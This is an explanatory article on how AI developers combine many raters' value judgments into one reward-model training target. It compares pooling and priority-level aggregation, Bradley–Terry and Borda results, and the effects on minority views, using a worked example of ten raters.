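# Combining many raters' value judgments without losing minority views

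## How raters' judgments become a training target

The model behind an AI chatbot first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent but gives it no consistent way of treating the person asking a question. Developers then pay people, called raters, to judge the model's answers, and adjust the model until it produces more of what the raters approved. A judgment is one rater's answer to one question, such as "response A is better" or "honesty matters twice as much as kindness".

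A project may employ thousands of raters, but the model learns from a single training target, so the developer needs a rule for combining the raters' judgments. Nearly any rule will do if the raters agree, but if they disagree because they hold different values, the rule determines whose values the model learns. Scholars have studied this kind of problem since the eighteenth century, in a field now called social choice theory. AI researchers draw on this field and on methods developed by decision analysts, who help organisations weigh competing goals.

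### Collecting the judgments

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors at OpenAI read real prompts from ChatGPT users. For each prompt, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT generated. One instruction guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves each contractor to decide how much warmth is appropriate. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told Cox that it also uses human review.

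In the simplest format, a rater scores a single response, often from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes adding how much better it is on a scale of five or eight steps. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparisons are the most common format, and developers usually train on them even when they also have scores. One likely reason is that a strict rater may give a 3 where a generous rater gives a 4, even though both would pick the same winner. Scores can also be converted into comparisons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with HelpSteer2, a public dataset of 1-to-5 scores from the chip company NVIDIA, by subtracting one response's score from the other's. They counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a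 significant one.

Developers can also ask raters about the values behind the responses. In 2025 OpenAI had participants rank responses to prompts where the ideal behaviour might be subjective, and used the rankings and the participants' reasons to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In later work described on its alignment blog, OpenAI had each participant rank the responses and then score six criteria that a response might meet, from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether the participant wanted the model to meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Decision analysts instead ask which of two values matters more, and how many times more.

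### From judgments to a reward model

No company can pay a person to judge every answer a chatbot might give. Developers therefore train a second model, a reward model, to predict what raters would choose, and use its scores in the raters' place. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure. Each record in the data consists of a prompt, the response that the rater preferred and the response that the rater passed over. The reward model gives every response a score, r, and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts a difference in scores into a chance of winning:

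P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two responses have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.85 gives A a 70% chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If seven of ten raters chose A and no other data affected the two scores, A would end up 0.85 ahead. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot model. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

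Many developers settle disagreement before training. As Halpern and colleagues note, they take a majority vote on each pair and discard the split as noise, so a seven-to-three vote for response A is recorded the same way as a ten-to-zero vote. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that some of the best-known public preference datasets contain either one rater's label per item or a single consensus label, so their users cannot tell who dissented.

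The usual explanation of the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each response has one true quality, which raters perceive imperfectly, so the better response wins more often but not always. Under this assumption, the three raters who chose B misjudged. But seven people who like blunt advice and three who dislike it would produce the same seven-to-three record, and the same lead of 0.85, without anyone misjudging.

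### Error and values

Raters often disagree. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of the pairs, counting "tie" as an answer.

Some of that is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes as ordinary causes. A contractor told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they either chose at random or picked the worst response on purpose. Honest inconsistency probably matters more than sabotage. In an experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They took the same side again 73.9% of the time when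 they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample was small and the task was different, but the result is a reason to read less into the 50.1%, because two raters with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier judgments.

Other disagreements would remain however careful the raters were, because the task requires them to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and traced over 75% of them to causes other than rater error, such as an unclear prompt or the length and complexity of the response. Much of this disagreement is about taste. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and disputes over safety and refusals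 were less common than disputes over style. Disagreements about moral values, such as whether to tell someone a painful truth, are therefore probably much less common than the headline figures suggest. Jha found a hint that disagreement follows group lines. On pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, though some of that is chance because each group had only two people.

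Averaging raters' judgments works well for reducing error. Suppose one response really is better and each rater independently identifies it 70% of the time. A majority of eleven raters will then be right about 92% of the time, and adding more raters brings that figure closer to 100%. But when raters differ in values, there is no underlying fact for the average to approach. Hiring a thousand raters instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of how the population is split, but doesn't reduce the split.

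Researchers disagree about whether to average raters' judgments anyway. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that fitting a model to the average preference treats meaningful human variation as noise. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 346 papers on data labelling in *The Consensus Trap*, go further. They argue that the usual statistical models wrongly treat pluralism as error, and that workers in precarious jobs often give the answer the client seems to want, for fear of losing pay. If so, raters agree less than even their recorded answers suggest. But a chatbot has to give some answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, want systems to represent disagreement, yet they accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose an action. That exception is broad, because a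 developer who trains one ordinary reward model needs a single score for every response.

Research on pluralistic alignment takes up this objection by trying to design AI systems that serve or represent people with differing values. Proposals range from models that lay out several reasonable views in an answer to models that give each view about as often as people in a population hold it.

A developer often cannot tell which kind of disagreement is in the data, because a recorded choice looks the same either way. The rater may also have had no settled opinion and picked something because the form required it. One check is whether a rater answers related questions in a similar way, since a person who does is probably expressing a view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applied such a check to a dataset called PluriHarms. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but they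 varied by degrees, with no gap between a reliable group and an unreliable one, so any cut-off for "bad" raters would be arbitrary. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a test of whether a task's labels as a whole fit one shared truth or a separate truth for each individual, and hence whether combining them makes sense.

### Ten raters and three values

Suppose a user shows a chatbot their weak first novel and says they plan to quit their job to write full time. Ten raters have to decide how the chatbot should weigh three values in its reply: candour (telling the user that the book is weak), kindness (sparing the user's feelings) and autonomy (leaving the decision about the job to the user).

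A rater's priorities are the weights they give to the values, and they sum to one. Seven of the ten raters give candour 0.6, kindness 0.3 and autonomy 0.1. The other three give candour 0.1, kindness 0.3 and autonomy 0.6. The two groups give kindness the same weight but swap the weights of candour and autonomy.

Few people could write down such weights if somebody asked for them outright. The analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty devised, has them compare two values at a time instead. As Saaty, in *How To Make A Decision*, explains it, the rater names the more important of the two and picks a number from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more and 9 extremely more. The reverse comparison takes the reciprocal, so a rater who puts candour at 2 against kindness has also put kindness at 1/2 against candour. A set of n values needs n(n − 1)/2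 comparisons, which is three for three values and 45 for ten. Each answer stands for a ratio of two weights; *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), a recent application of the method to tasks such as legal classification, writes this as a_ij = w_i / w_j. The ten raters would therefore answer as follows:

| Comparison | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
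|---|---|---|
| Candour to kindness | 2 | 1/3 |
| Candour to autonomy | 6 | 1/6 |
| Kindness to autonomy | 3 | 1/2 |

To recover the priorities, write one rater's answers in a square table, with the values down the side and again along the top. For one of the seven:

| | Candour | Kindness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candour** | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Kindness** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Autonomy** | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

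The first column adds up to 5/3, and dividing each entry by that total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For one of the three, the first column is 1, 3 and 6, which adds up to 10 and gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The other columns give the same weights because these raters' answers are perfectly consistent. For example, if candour counts twice as much as kindness and kindness three times as much as autonomy, candour should count six times as much as autonomy, and it does.

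Real answers are seldom so consistent. Saaty worked with planners at a Pennsylvania hospital who were choosing a form of care for dying patients. They rated benefits to patients at 3 relative to benefits to the institution and at 5 relative to benefits to society, which implies a rating of 5/3 for the institution relative to society. They gave 3 instead. The three columns therefore give different weights for patients, 0.65, 0.69 and 0.56. One way to reach a compromise is to multiply the three entries in each row, take the cube root, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. This gives 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, which match the 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11 that Saaty reported to within rounding.

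The simplest way to combine the ten raters' judgments is to count votes on each pair of values and ignore the size of the ratios. Candour beats kindness, candour beats autonomy, and kindness beats autonomy, each by seven votes to three, so the resulting order is candour, kindness, autonomy. The three raters in the minority hold the reverse order, and leaving out their votes would not change the result.

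Rules that use the numbers can combine them at either of two points. Judgment-level aggregation merges the ten answers on candour against kindness into one group ratio, does the same for the other two comparisons, and derives a single set of priorities from the resulting table, without working out any individual rater's priorities. Priority-level aggregation first derives each of the ten raters' priorities, then merges those. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, call the first method AIJ (aggregating individual judgments) and the second AIP (aggregating individual priorities).

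## Pooling judgments: treating the raters as one decision-maker

Judgment-level aggregation needs an average for each question, but the arithmetic mean can favour a different value depending on which one is named first. On candour against kindness, seven of the ten raters answered 2 and three answered 1/3. The mean is 1.5, so candour appears to matter more. If the developer had asked about kindness against candour instead, the seven would have answered 1/2 and the three would have answered 3. The mean would then be 1.25, so kindness would appear to matter more, although no rater's view had changed.

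The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten answers together and takes the tenth root, avoids the problem. It gives 1.17 for candour against kindness and 0.86 for kindness against candour, which are reciprocals.

### Why the geometric mean

In 1983 Saaty and the mathematician János Aczél proved that ratio judgments leave very little choice of average. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, lists four conditions that only the geometric mean satisfies together:

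- Reciprocity: if every rater's answer turns upside down, so does the group's.
- The identical-judgment condition: if all raters give the same ratio, that is the group's ratio.
- Homogeneity: if every rater's ratio doubles, the group's ratio doubles.
- Separability: each answer enters the formula on its own, through the same function for every rater, and the formula then combines the results with an operation that behaves like addition.

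Without reciprocity, many averages would satisfy the theorem's conditions, including the arithmetic mean. Summaries of the theorem, such as Forman and Peniwati's, often leave out separability, but it matters a good deal to a minority. The median satisfies the other three conditions, and the medians of the ten raters' answers are 2, 6 and 3, the same answers the seven gave. Separability rules out the median because a rater's answer may have no effect on it.

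Dijkstra (2011), in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*, reached the same average from a requirement that is easier to accept: if every rater is consistent, the group should be too. Arithmetic means don't meet this requirement. With arithmetic means, candour is rated 1.5 times kindness and kindness 2.25 times autonomy, which implies that candour is 3.4 times autonomy, but the raters' direct comparisons of candour with autonomy average 4.25. The geometric means for the same three comparisons are 1.17, 1.75 and 2.05, which are consistent because 1.17 times 1.75 is 2.05. Dijkstra showed that, given a few mild conditions, only geometric means, weighted or unweighted, preserve consistency.

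Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Saaty argued that the theorem doesn't apply to the method because it combines ratios, which carry more information than rankings. His argument depends on one rater's 3 meaning the same as another's, which the method assumes.

### When a group should act as one

These results make the group as coherent as a single careful person, which is valuable if the group is supposed to act like one. Forman and Peniwati argue that this applies when the members of an organisation are willing, or required, to give up their own preferences for its good. The members then pool their judgments and the group becomes "a new 'individual'", so nobody needs to work out what each member would have chosen. Forman and Peniwati accept that pooling can rank one option above another even when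 every member prefers the second, but they consider this irrelevant for such a group. For people who act in their own right and hold different values, they recommend combining each person's priorities instead of their judgments.

Other advice in decision analysis is similar. Forman and Peniwati report that Saaty recommended pooling for novices and separate assessments for experts. *My part is bigger than yours* (Kułakowski and Szybowski, 2024) describes pooling as the recommended method when experts have agreed on a common framework beforehand.

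Much paid rating fits this description. A contractor who likes curt answers but follows a guide that requires warm ones has set a personal preference aside for the job. If two such contractors disagree about what the guide requires, one of them may have misread it. The argument doesn't extend to the participants in OpenAI's Model Spec study, because its purpose was to learn their own views. Even for routine work, the argument is weaker than it looks. If the guide leaves the right amount of warmth to the contractors, their ratings again depend on their personal values, and people who set their preferences aside because they need the pay haven't agreed to a common aim in any strong sense.

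There is also a statistical argument for pooling. Andrecut (2014), in *Decision Making via AHP*, models rater m's answer on values i and j as a true ratio multiplied by an error:

a_ij^(m) = (u_i / u_j) × ε_ij^(m)

The weights u are the same for every rater, which amounts to assuming that all the raters are measuring the same thing. Under that assumption, the geometric mean of their answers gives the weights that fit best by least squares on the logarithms. Averaging this way largely cancels independent errors. Dijkstra estimated typical errors of a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5, based on anecdotal evidence that people are seldom wrong by more than a factor of two. For the geometric mean of ten raters, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.12 to 1.14.

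### The ten raters pooled

The pooled ratios for the ten raters are 1.17 (candour to kindness), 2.05 (candour to autonomy) and 1.75 (kindness to autonomy). Setting autonomy at 1 makes kindness 1.75 and candour 2.05, and dividing each by their total of 4.80 gives the group's priorities:

| Value | Each of the seven | Each of the three | Arithmetic average of the ten | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
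| Candour | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Kindness | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Autonomy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The pooled ranking is still the majority's, but the three raters in the minority had a large effect on the weights. The seven in the majority wanted candour to count twice as much as kindness, but in the pooled result the two values count almost equally.

All ten raters gave kindness a weight of 0.30, but its pooled weight is 0.37. The identical-judgment condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies to ratios and the raters did not agree on any ratio. The increase occurs because a geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean whenever the numbers differ. The geometric means of the ten weights are 0.35 for candour, 0.30 for kindness and 0.17 for autonomy. These add up to only 0.82, so all three have to rise by about a fifth to sum to one. Kindness gains from this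 rescaling because averaging had not lowered its weight. This kind of pooling therefore moves weight from values that raters dispute to values they agree on, and autonomy, which the three raters put first, ends up below its arithmetic average of 0.25.

That calculation started from the raters' priorities, yet it gave the same answer as pooling their ratios. Dijkstra and Andrecut both show that this is true in general if the developer uses geometric means at both stages. The choice between pooling judgments and pooling priorities matters when the developer averages priorities arithmetically. It can also matter with more than three values if the developer derives priorities by Saaty's preferred method, which uses the principal eigenvector of each table.

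### Reward models pool too

Few AI developers use Saaty's method, but standard reward learning also merges the raters' judgments without working out what any one rater wants. Training looks for the scores r that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, a sum over all the recorded comparisons:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))

Each term depends on which response won and which lost. As in Andrecut's model, nothing in the formula identifies the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context", which is information that affects the answers but that the reward model never receives.

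With only two responses, the fitted scores follow the majority. With three or more, they follow a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. A response's Borda score is its average chance of beating a rival drawn at random from the candidates. If the data are unlimited and every response can take any score, the scores that minimise the loss put the responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

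1. Raise the score of one response, y, very slightly. The expected loss changes in proportion to the average, over rivals z, of the predicted chance that y beats z minus the actual chance.
2. At the minimum this average must be zero, so the average predicted chance equals the average actual chance, which is y's Borda score.
3. The average predicted chance is f(r_y), where f(t) is the average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − r_z))). The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher r.

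(For f to be the same for every response, the rivals include y itself, and a draw against itself counts as a tie.)

The equality in step 2 goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to RLHF, and in a small synthetic test the scores they fitted closely followed the Borda scores. Real reward models fit the theorem less well because they use the same parameters to score every response. As a result, they can rank two responses in the wrong order even when all the raters agree on which is better.

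### Breadth of support

Suppose the chatbot drafts three replies to the novelist. The first is blunt about the book's faults. The second is tactful, naming a few faults and leaving the decision about the job to the user. The third is flattering. From best to worst, the seven raters would plausibly rank them blunt, tactful, flattering, and the three would rank them tactful, flattering, blunt.

70% of the raters prefer the blunt reply to each of its rivals, so its Borda score is 0.70 (leaving out the draw against itself, which doesn't affect the order here). Only 30% prefer the tactful reply to the blunt one, but everyone prefers it to flattery, so it scores 0.65. Flattery scores 0.15. The tactful reply comes close to winning, although only three raters put it first, because nobody puts it last.

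Borda scores reward broad support because each rater's choice between two responses counts as one win, however strong the preference. Among five responses, one that half the raters rank first and half rank last scores 0.50, while one that everybody ranks second scores 0.75. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note the classic complaint that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

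*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a defect. In its example, three people rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons and blue wins six, so a model trained on the pooled data would favour red, although most of the group put blue first. The paper argues that the majority's first choice should win.

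Red is arguably the better result for anyone concerned about minorities, because two people rank it first and the other three rank it second. Maura-Rivero and colleagues have a stronger objection, that red's win depends on green. If green is removed, blue beats red by three to two, although nobody has changed their mind about either colour. The protection that a Borda score gives a minority therefore depends partly on which other options are present. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that averaging can dilute what a large group strongly prefers and can also smooth away preferences that are rare but important.

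### Near-duplicates

The same problem can easily arise with a chatbot. Developers usually sample the candidate responses from a model, which tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Suppose the model produces a second flattering reply, nearly identical to the first. The blunt reply still beats each rival with 70% of the raters, so its score stays at 0.70. The tactful reply now beats two rivals with all raters, so its score rises from 0.65 to 0.77 and it wins. Adding a paraphrase of a reply that no rater ranked first has changed the winner. More generally, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the learned reward depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

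Halpern and colleagues describe a way to fix this by giving each response less weight the more similar responses there are. If the two flattering replies count half each, the tactful reply returns to 0.65 and the blunt one wins again. But the developer has to decide how to measure similarity, and under a crude measure, two replies that differ by a single "not" may count as duplicates.

Raters could also manipulate the scores. With both flattering replies present, two of the seven could put the blunt reply back in first place by pretending to prefer flattery to tact. Contractors who never see other raters' answers have little reason to try this. The risk is more serious in a public consultation, where organised groups may care about the result.

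### Voting before training

Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair of responses, which changes the rule. The recorded chance that one response beats another is then either 1 or 0, and the average of these numbers for a response is the share of rivals it defeats. Ranking responses by that share is Copeland's rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) explains that this rule counts which response wins each contest and ignores the margin.

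In this example, the blunt reply is the majority's first choice, and under Copeland's rule it beats every rival whether or not the duplicate flattering reply is included. But the three minority raters now have no effect, because the training data would be exactly the same if they all changed their rankings to match the other seven. Under Borda scoring, their answers lowered the blunt reply's score to 0.70 and brought the tactful reply within 0.05 of it. A developer who treats the vote as routine data cleaning removes most of the influence that pooling gives a minority.

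A dataset with one label per pair probably works much the same way, since a single label is also a clear win or loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each comparison. The majority on each pair may then be just one person's judgment, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

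### What pooling offers and what it costs dissenters

Pooling's main practical advantage is that it needs very little from each rater. A developer needs at least nine answers from one person to derive that person's priorities over ten values, but pooling can use a single answer from each of many people. Chatbots can produce an almost unlimited number of responses, and each rater sees only a tiny fraction of them, so developers cannot get a complete ranking from every rater. However, when each rater gives so few answers, a pair's result also depends on who happened to judge it.

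Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward learning recovers the order of the average ratings if each rater's departures from the average are random and have the same distribution for every response. Pooling then loses nothing that matters. Errors from inattention might roughly fit this condition, but differences in values don't, because a dissenting group departs from the average in the same direction on the same kinds of response.

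They also tested a reward model trained on two standards at once. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The test used prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness half did so 52.4% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25.1% of the time. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the pooled model was nearly as accurate as the helpfulness model (68.2% against 72.6%). Pooling therefore preserved most of the helpfulness standard but lost much of the harmlessness standard, a balance nobody had chosen. The two standards came from instructions rather than the raters' own values, but the loss function would treat a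 clash of values the same way.

A developer could separate the two halves of this dataset again because the records show which instructions applied. Developers seldom have such records for dissenting raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The pooled model learns to mention the grants less often, but it doesn't learn that the users who wanted the information were the ones who needed it, so it can't make an exception for them.

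Pooled judgments can retain some trace of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Relative to the differences between responses, the ranges were wider on the combined data than on either half. A developer could use such a model to find the responses that divide people, but not to find out who holds which view.

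The pooled ratios contain even less information. Ten raters who all gave candour 0.43, kindness 0.37 and autonomy 0.21 would produce the same group table, to within rounding, as the seven and the three combined. A developer who kept only that table could not tell whether the raters agreed or split into two camps with opposite priorities.

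## Combining each rater's own priorities

With priority-level aggregation, a developer has each rater's own priorities before combining them, so the developer can see that the ten raters split seven to three.

### The case for complete views

A rater's answers depend on one another. The three raters who put autonomy first give it 0.6 of their weight, which leaves 0.4 for candour and kindness together. How they compare candour with kindness is part of how they weigh all three values. Pooling separates that comparison from the rest of their answers and merges it with those of seven people who see the whole question differently. This hardly matters when raters are applying a company's guide. But people who speak for themselves, such as participants in a public consultation, have a claim to count as individuals with worked-out positions, which consist of trade-offs between values.

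Combining each rater's own priorities also has practical advantages. A developer can show a rater the weights derived from their answers and ask whether those weights look right, which is impossible with a pooled table. The developer can also try several ways of combining the same priorities without going back to the raters. The raters don't all need to answer the same questions, because one person's weights can be derived from an incomplete set of comparisons, as Kułakowski and Szybowski point out. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called WeBuildAI that applies this approach directly. People with a stake in a decision each design a model of their own beliefs, and each model casts one vote.

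Some analysts report the range of individual results. Meixner, Hackl and Haas (2020), in *Transforming AHP Group Decisions into Fuzzy Priorities*, asked eight experts from industry, farming, NGOs, government and science to weigh criteria for the sustainability of palm oil. The weight on ecology ran from 0.22 to 0.69 and the weight on economics from 0.05 to 0.46, so they reported a minimum, mean and maximum for each criterion. Pooling the experts' judgments put rapeseed oil first with 0.43 and certified palm oil second with 0.36. Across the full range of opinion, rapeseed oil scored from 0.13 to 0.97 and certified palm oil from 0.10 to 0.89, which makes the pooled ranking look much less secure. These ranges overstate the disagreement, because the method multiplies the lowest weights at each level even when they come from different experts. Meixner and colleagues accept that pooling is more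 appropriate when a group has to make a decision. A developer who trains one chatbot usually has to make one.

### Arithmetic or geometric mean

Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994), in *Group Preference Aggregation Methods Employed in AHP*, found that nobody had formally evaluated how decision analysts combined group members' views. They recommended a weighted arithmetic mean of the members' priorities because it has the Pareto property, meaning that if every rater ranks x above y, the group does too. Pooled judgments can violate this property. Forman and Peniwati replied that the geometric mean of priorities also has the property, so either mean would do. Van Den Honert and Lootsma, in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, also defended geometric means and attributed the Pareto violations to how analysts had modelled the group's decision.

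Forman and Peniwati wrote that the arithmetic mean is simpler and more familiar, while the geometric mean suits numbers whose ratios are meaningful, such as priorities. They recommended the geometric mean.

For the ten raters, the choice of mean makes only a modest difference. Autonomy, which the minority puts first, gets 0.25 from the arithmetic mean and 0.21 from the geometric mean, while kindness gets 0.30 and 0.37.

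The two means can also disagree about which value comes first. If one of the seven changes sides, making the split six to four, the arithmetic mean gives candour 0.40, kindness 0.30 and autonomy 0.30. The geometric mean gives candour 0.37, kindness 0.38 and autonomy 0.26, which puts kindness first although all ten raters rank it second. That might be a sensible compromise between the two camps, but a developer who chose the geometric mean for technical reasons may not expect it.

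With a geometric mean, a single rater can also greatly reduce a value's group weight by giving it a very small weight. If one of the original seven cuts autonomy from 0.1 to 0.001 and moves the difference to candour, the arithmetic mean for autonomy falls from 0.25 to 0.24, but the geometric result falls from 0.21 to 0.14. A weight of exactly zero would remove autonomy from the group's priorities, whatever the other nine raters wanted. Saaty's 1-to-9 scale limits this effect, because a consistent rater with three values cannot give any of them less than 1/19, or about 0.05. There is no such minimum when a developer asks people to type in their weights.

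In *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023) make the most developed argument against the arithmetic mean. They argue that a weight of 0.3 for kindness means nothing by itself, because priorities express only how important one value is relative to another. They therefore recommend averaging the ratios between weights on a logarithmic scale, which gives the rescaled geometric mean. They report that most analysts still use the arithmetic mean.

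For the ten raters, the arithmetic mean gives candour 1.5 times as much weight as kindness. If the developer deletes autonomy from the list and rescales each rater's two remaining weights, the ratio drops to 1.18, though nobody has changed their mind about candour or kindness. Under the geometric mean, the ratio is 1.17 before and after the deletion. The arithmetic result changes because the three raters had put most of their weight on autonomy, which left them with less influence over the other two values.

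That looks like a defect if only ratios matter. But if each person has a fixed total weight to divide among values, it seems reasonable that people who give a lot to one value have less left for the rest. Mohammadi and colleagues say their analysis ends the debate, but it does so only for people who accept their starting point.

They also propose a version of the geometric mean that automatically gives less weight to raters whose priorities deviate from most people's. This helps against careless answers, but in the running example the deviating raters are the three who put autonomy first, and their answers are perfectly consistent. The paper also suggests using the same calculation to identify who disagrees so that the whole group can negotiate, which would serve dissenters better.

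### When the two levels give the same answer

Simple arithmetic explains why the two levels of aggregation coincide when the developer uses geometric means throughout. Before rescaling, a rater's weight for a value is the geometric mean of that value's row:

w_i^(m) ∝ (a_i1^(m) × a_i2^(m) × … × a_in^(m))^(1/n)

Here m is the rater and n is the number of values. Combining k raters means multiplying k of these weights together and taking the kth root. The result is the product of all n × k answers in the row, raised to the power 1/(nk). Pooling the raters' answers first multiplies the same answers in a different order. Making each rater's weights sum to one multiplies them all by the same number, which cancels when the developer rescales the group's weights.

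The three raters therefore gain nothing from having their complete views worked out first if the developer then combines those views with a geometric mean. This undercuts much of the case for priority-level aggregation as a protection for minorities, because keeping the priorities separate makes dissent visible but doesn't change the result.

Combining raters' priorities can give a different result from pooling their answers if the developer averages the priorities arithmetically, or applies Saaty's eigenvector method to inconsistent answers. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) gives an example with two raters and five options, in which every answer is 1, 2 or 1/2. Both raters' priorities put the first option ahead of the second, by 23.06 to 22.43 out of 100, but pooling their answers puts the second ahead, by 23.12 to 22.69. The eigenvector method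 cannot cause such a reversal with only three options, because it then gives the same weights as geometric means. Bozóki and Csató note that researchers have not yet studied how likely these reversals are.

The levels also diverge when raters judge both the values and how well each option serves them. Suppose all ten raters agree that the blunt reply to the novelist is nine times as candid as the tactful one, and that the tactful reply is nine times as kind and respects autonomy twice as well. A reply's score is the sum, over the three values, of its share on each value times that value's weight. The blunt reply's share on candour, for example, is 0.9.

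| | Blunt reply | Tactful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Each of the three | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Raters' scores combined, by either mean | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Judgments pooled first | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The reversal occurs because the scores involve addition as well as multiplication, so the order of the steps now matters. Here pooling favours the minority's preferred reply because it gives extra weight to kindness, while combining complete views favours the majority's choice. Other numbers could produce the opposite result. In Forman and Peniwati's own example, which includes judgments as lopsided as 99 to 1, pooling selects an option that all three people like less than the alternative.

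### A separate output for each rater

Machine-learning researchers arrived at a similar idea from a different direction. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a hate-speech detector that learns to predict each rater's labels separately:

1. A shared language model turns each post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each rater has a small output layer, called a head, that converts those numbers into a prediction of that rater's label.
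3. During training, a rater's labels adjust that rater's own head and the shared model, so every head benefits from everybody's labels.
4. Given a new post, every head makes a prediction, and the majority of the predictions becomes the system's answer.

The shared model was tested on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 raters with about three labels per post. It scored 59.5 at predicting the majority's label on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. A standard model trained directly on majority labels scored 57.3. Voting before training probably adds noise, because a post's majority label depends on which raters happened to see it, and two posts containing the same phrase can end up with opposite labels. Training a separate model for each rater scored only 53.5, because some raters had labelled too few posts. The shared model took 22 minutes to train, compared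 with 20 for the standard model and 158 for the separate ones.

However, step 4 pools the raters again. If seven of ten heads predict that their raters would choose the blunt reply and three predict the tactful one, the system picks the blunt reply, just as it would have if the developer had taken a vote before training. The improved score also doesn't show that dissenters fared better, because it measures agreement with the majority.

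The heads' predictions can be used for more than a majority vote. Their spread matched the raters' disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did, so a moderation team could send divisive posts to a person. A company could also use different heads in communities with different values. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that a developer who reweights the heads to predict the majority better could marginalise dissenters even more than an ordinary majority vote does. They also suggest keeping only the best-performing heads, but this carries the same risk if "best" means closest to the majority.

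### Choosing a jury

In Gordon and colleagues' jury learning, the main decision is, in effect, whose judgments to count. The person deploying a model specifies a panel, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of political views. Like a film recommender, the system combines information about a comment, the individual rater and the rater's groups to predict how each rater in the dataset would score the comment. It then draws raters at random to fill the twelve seats and averages their predicted scores. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median average, so an unusual draw has little effect.

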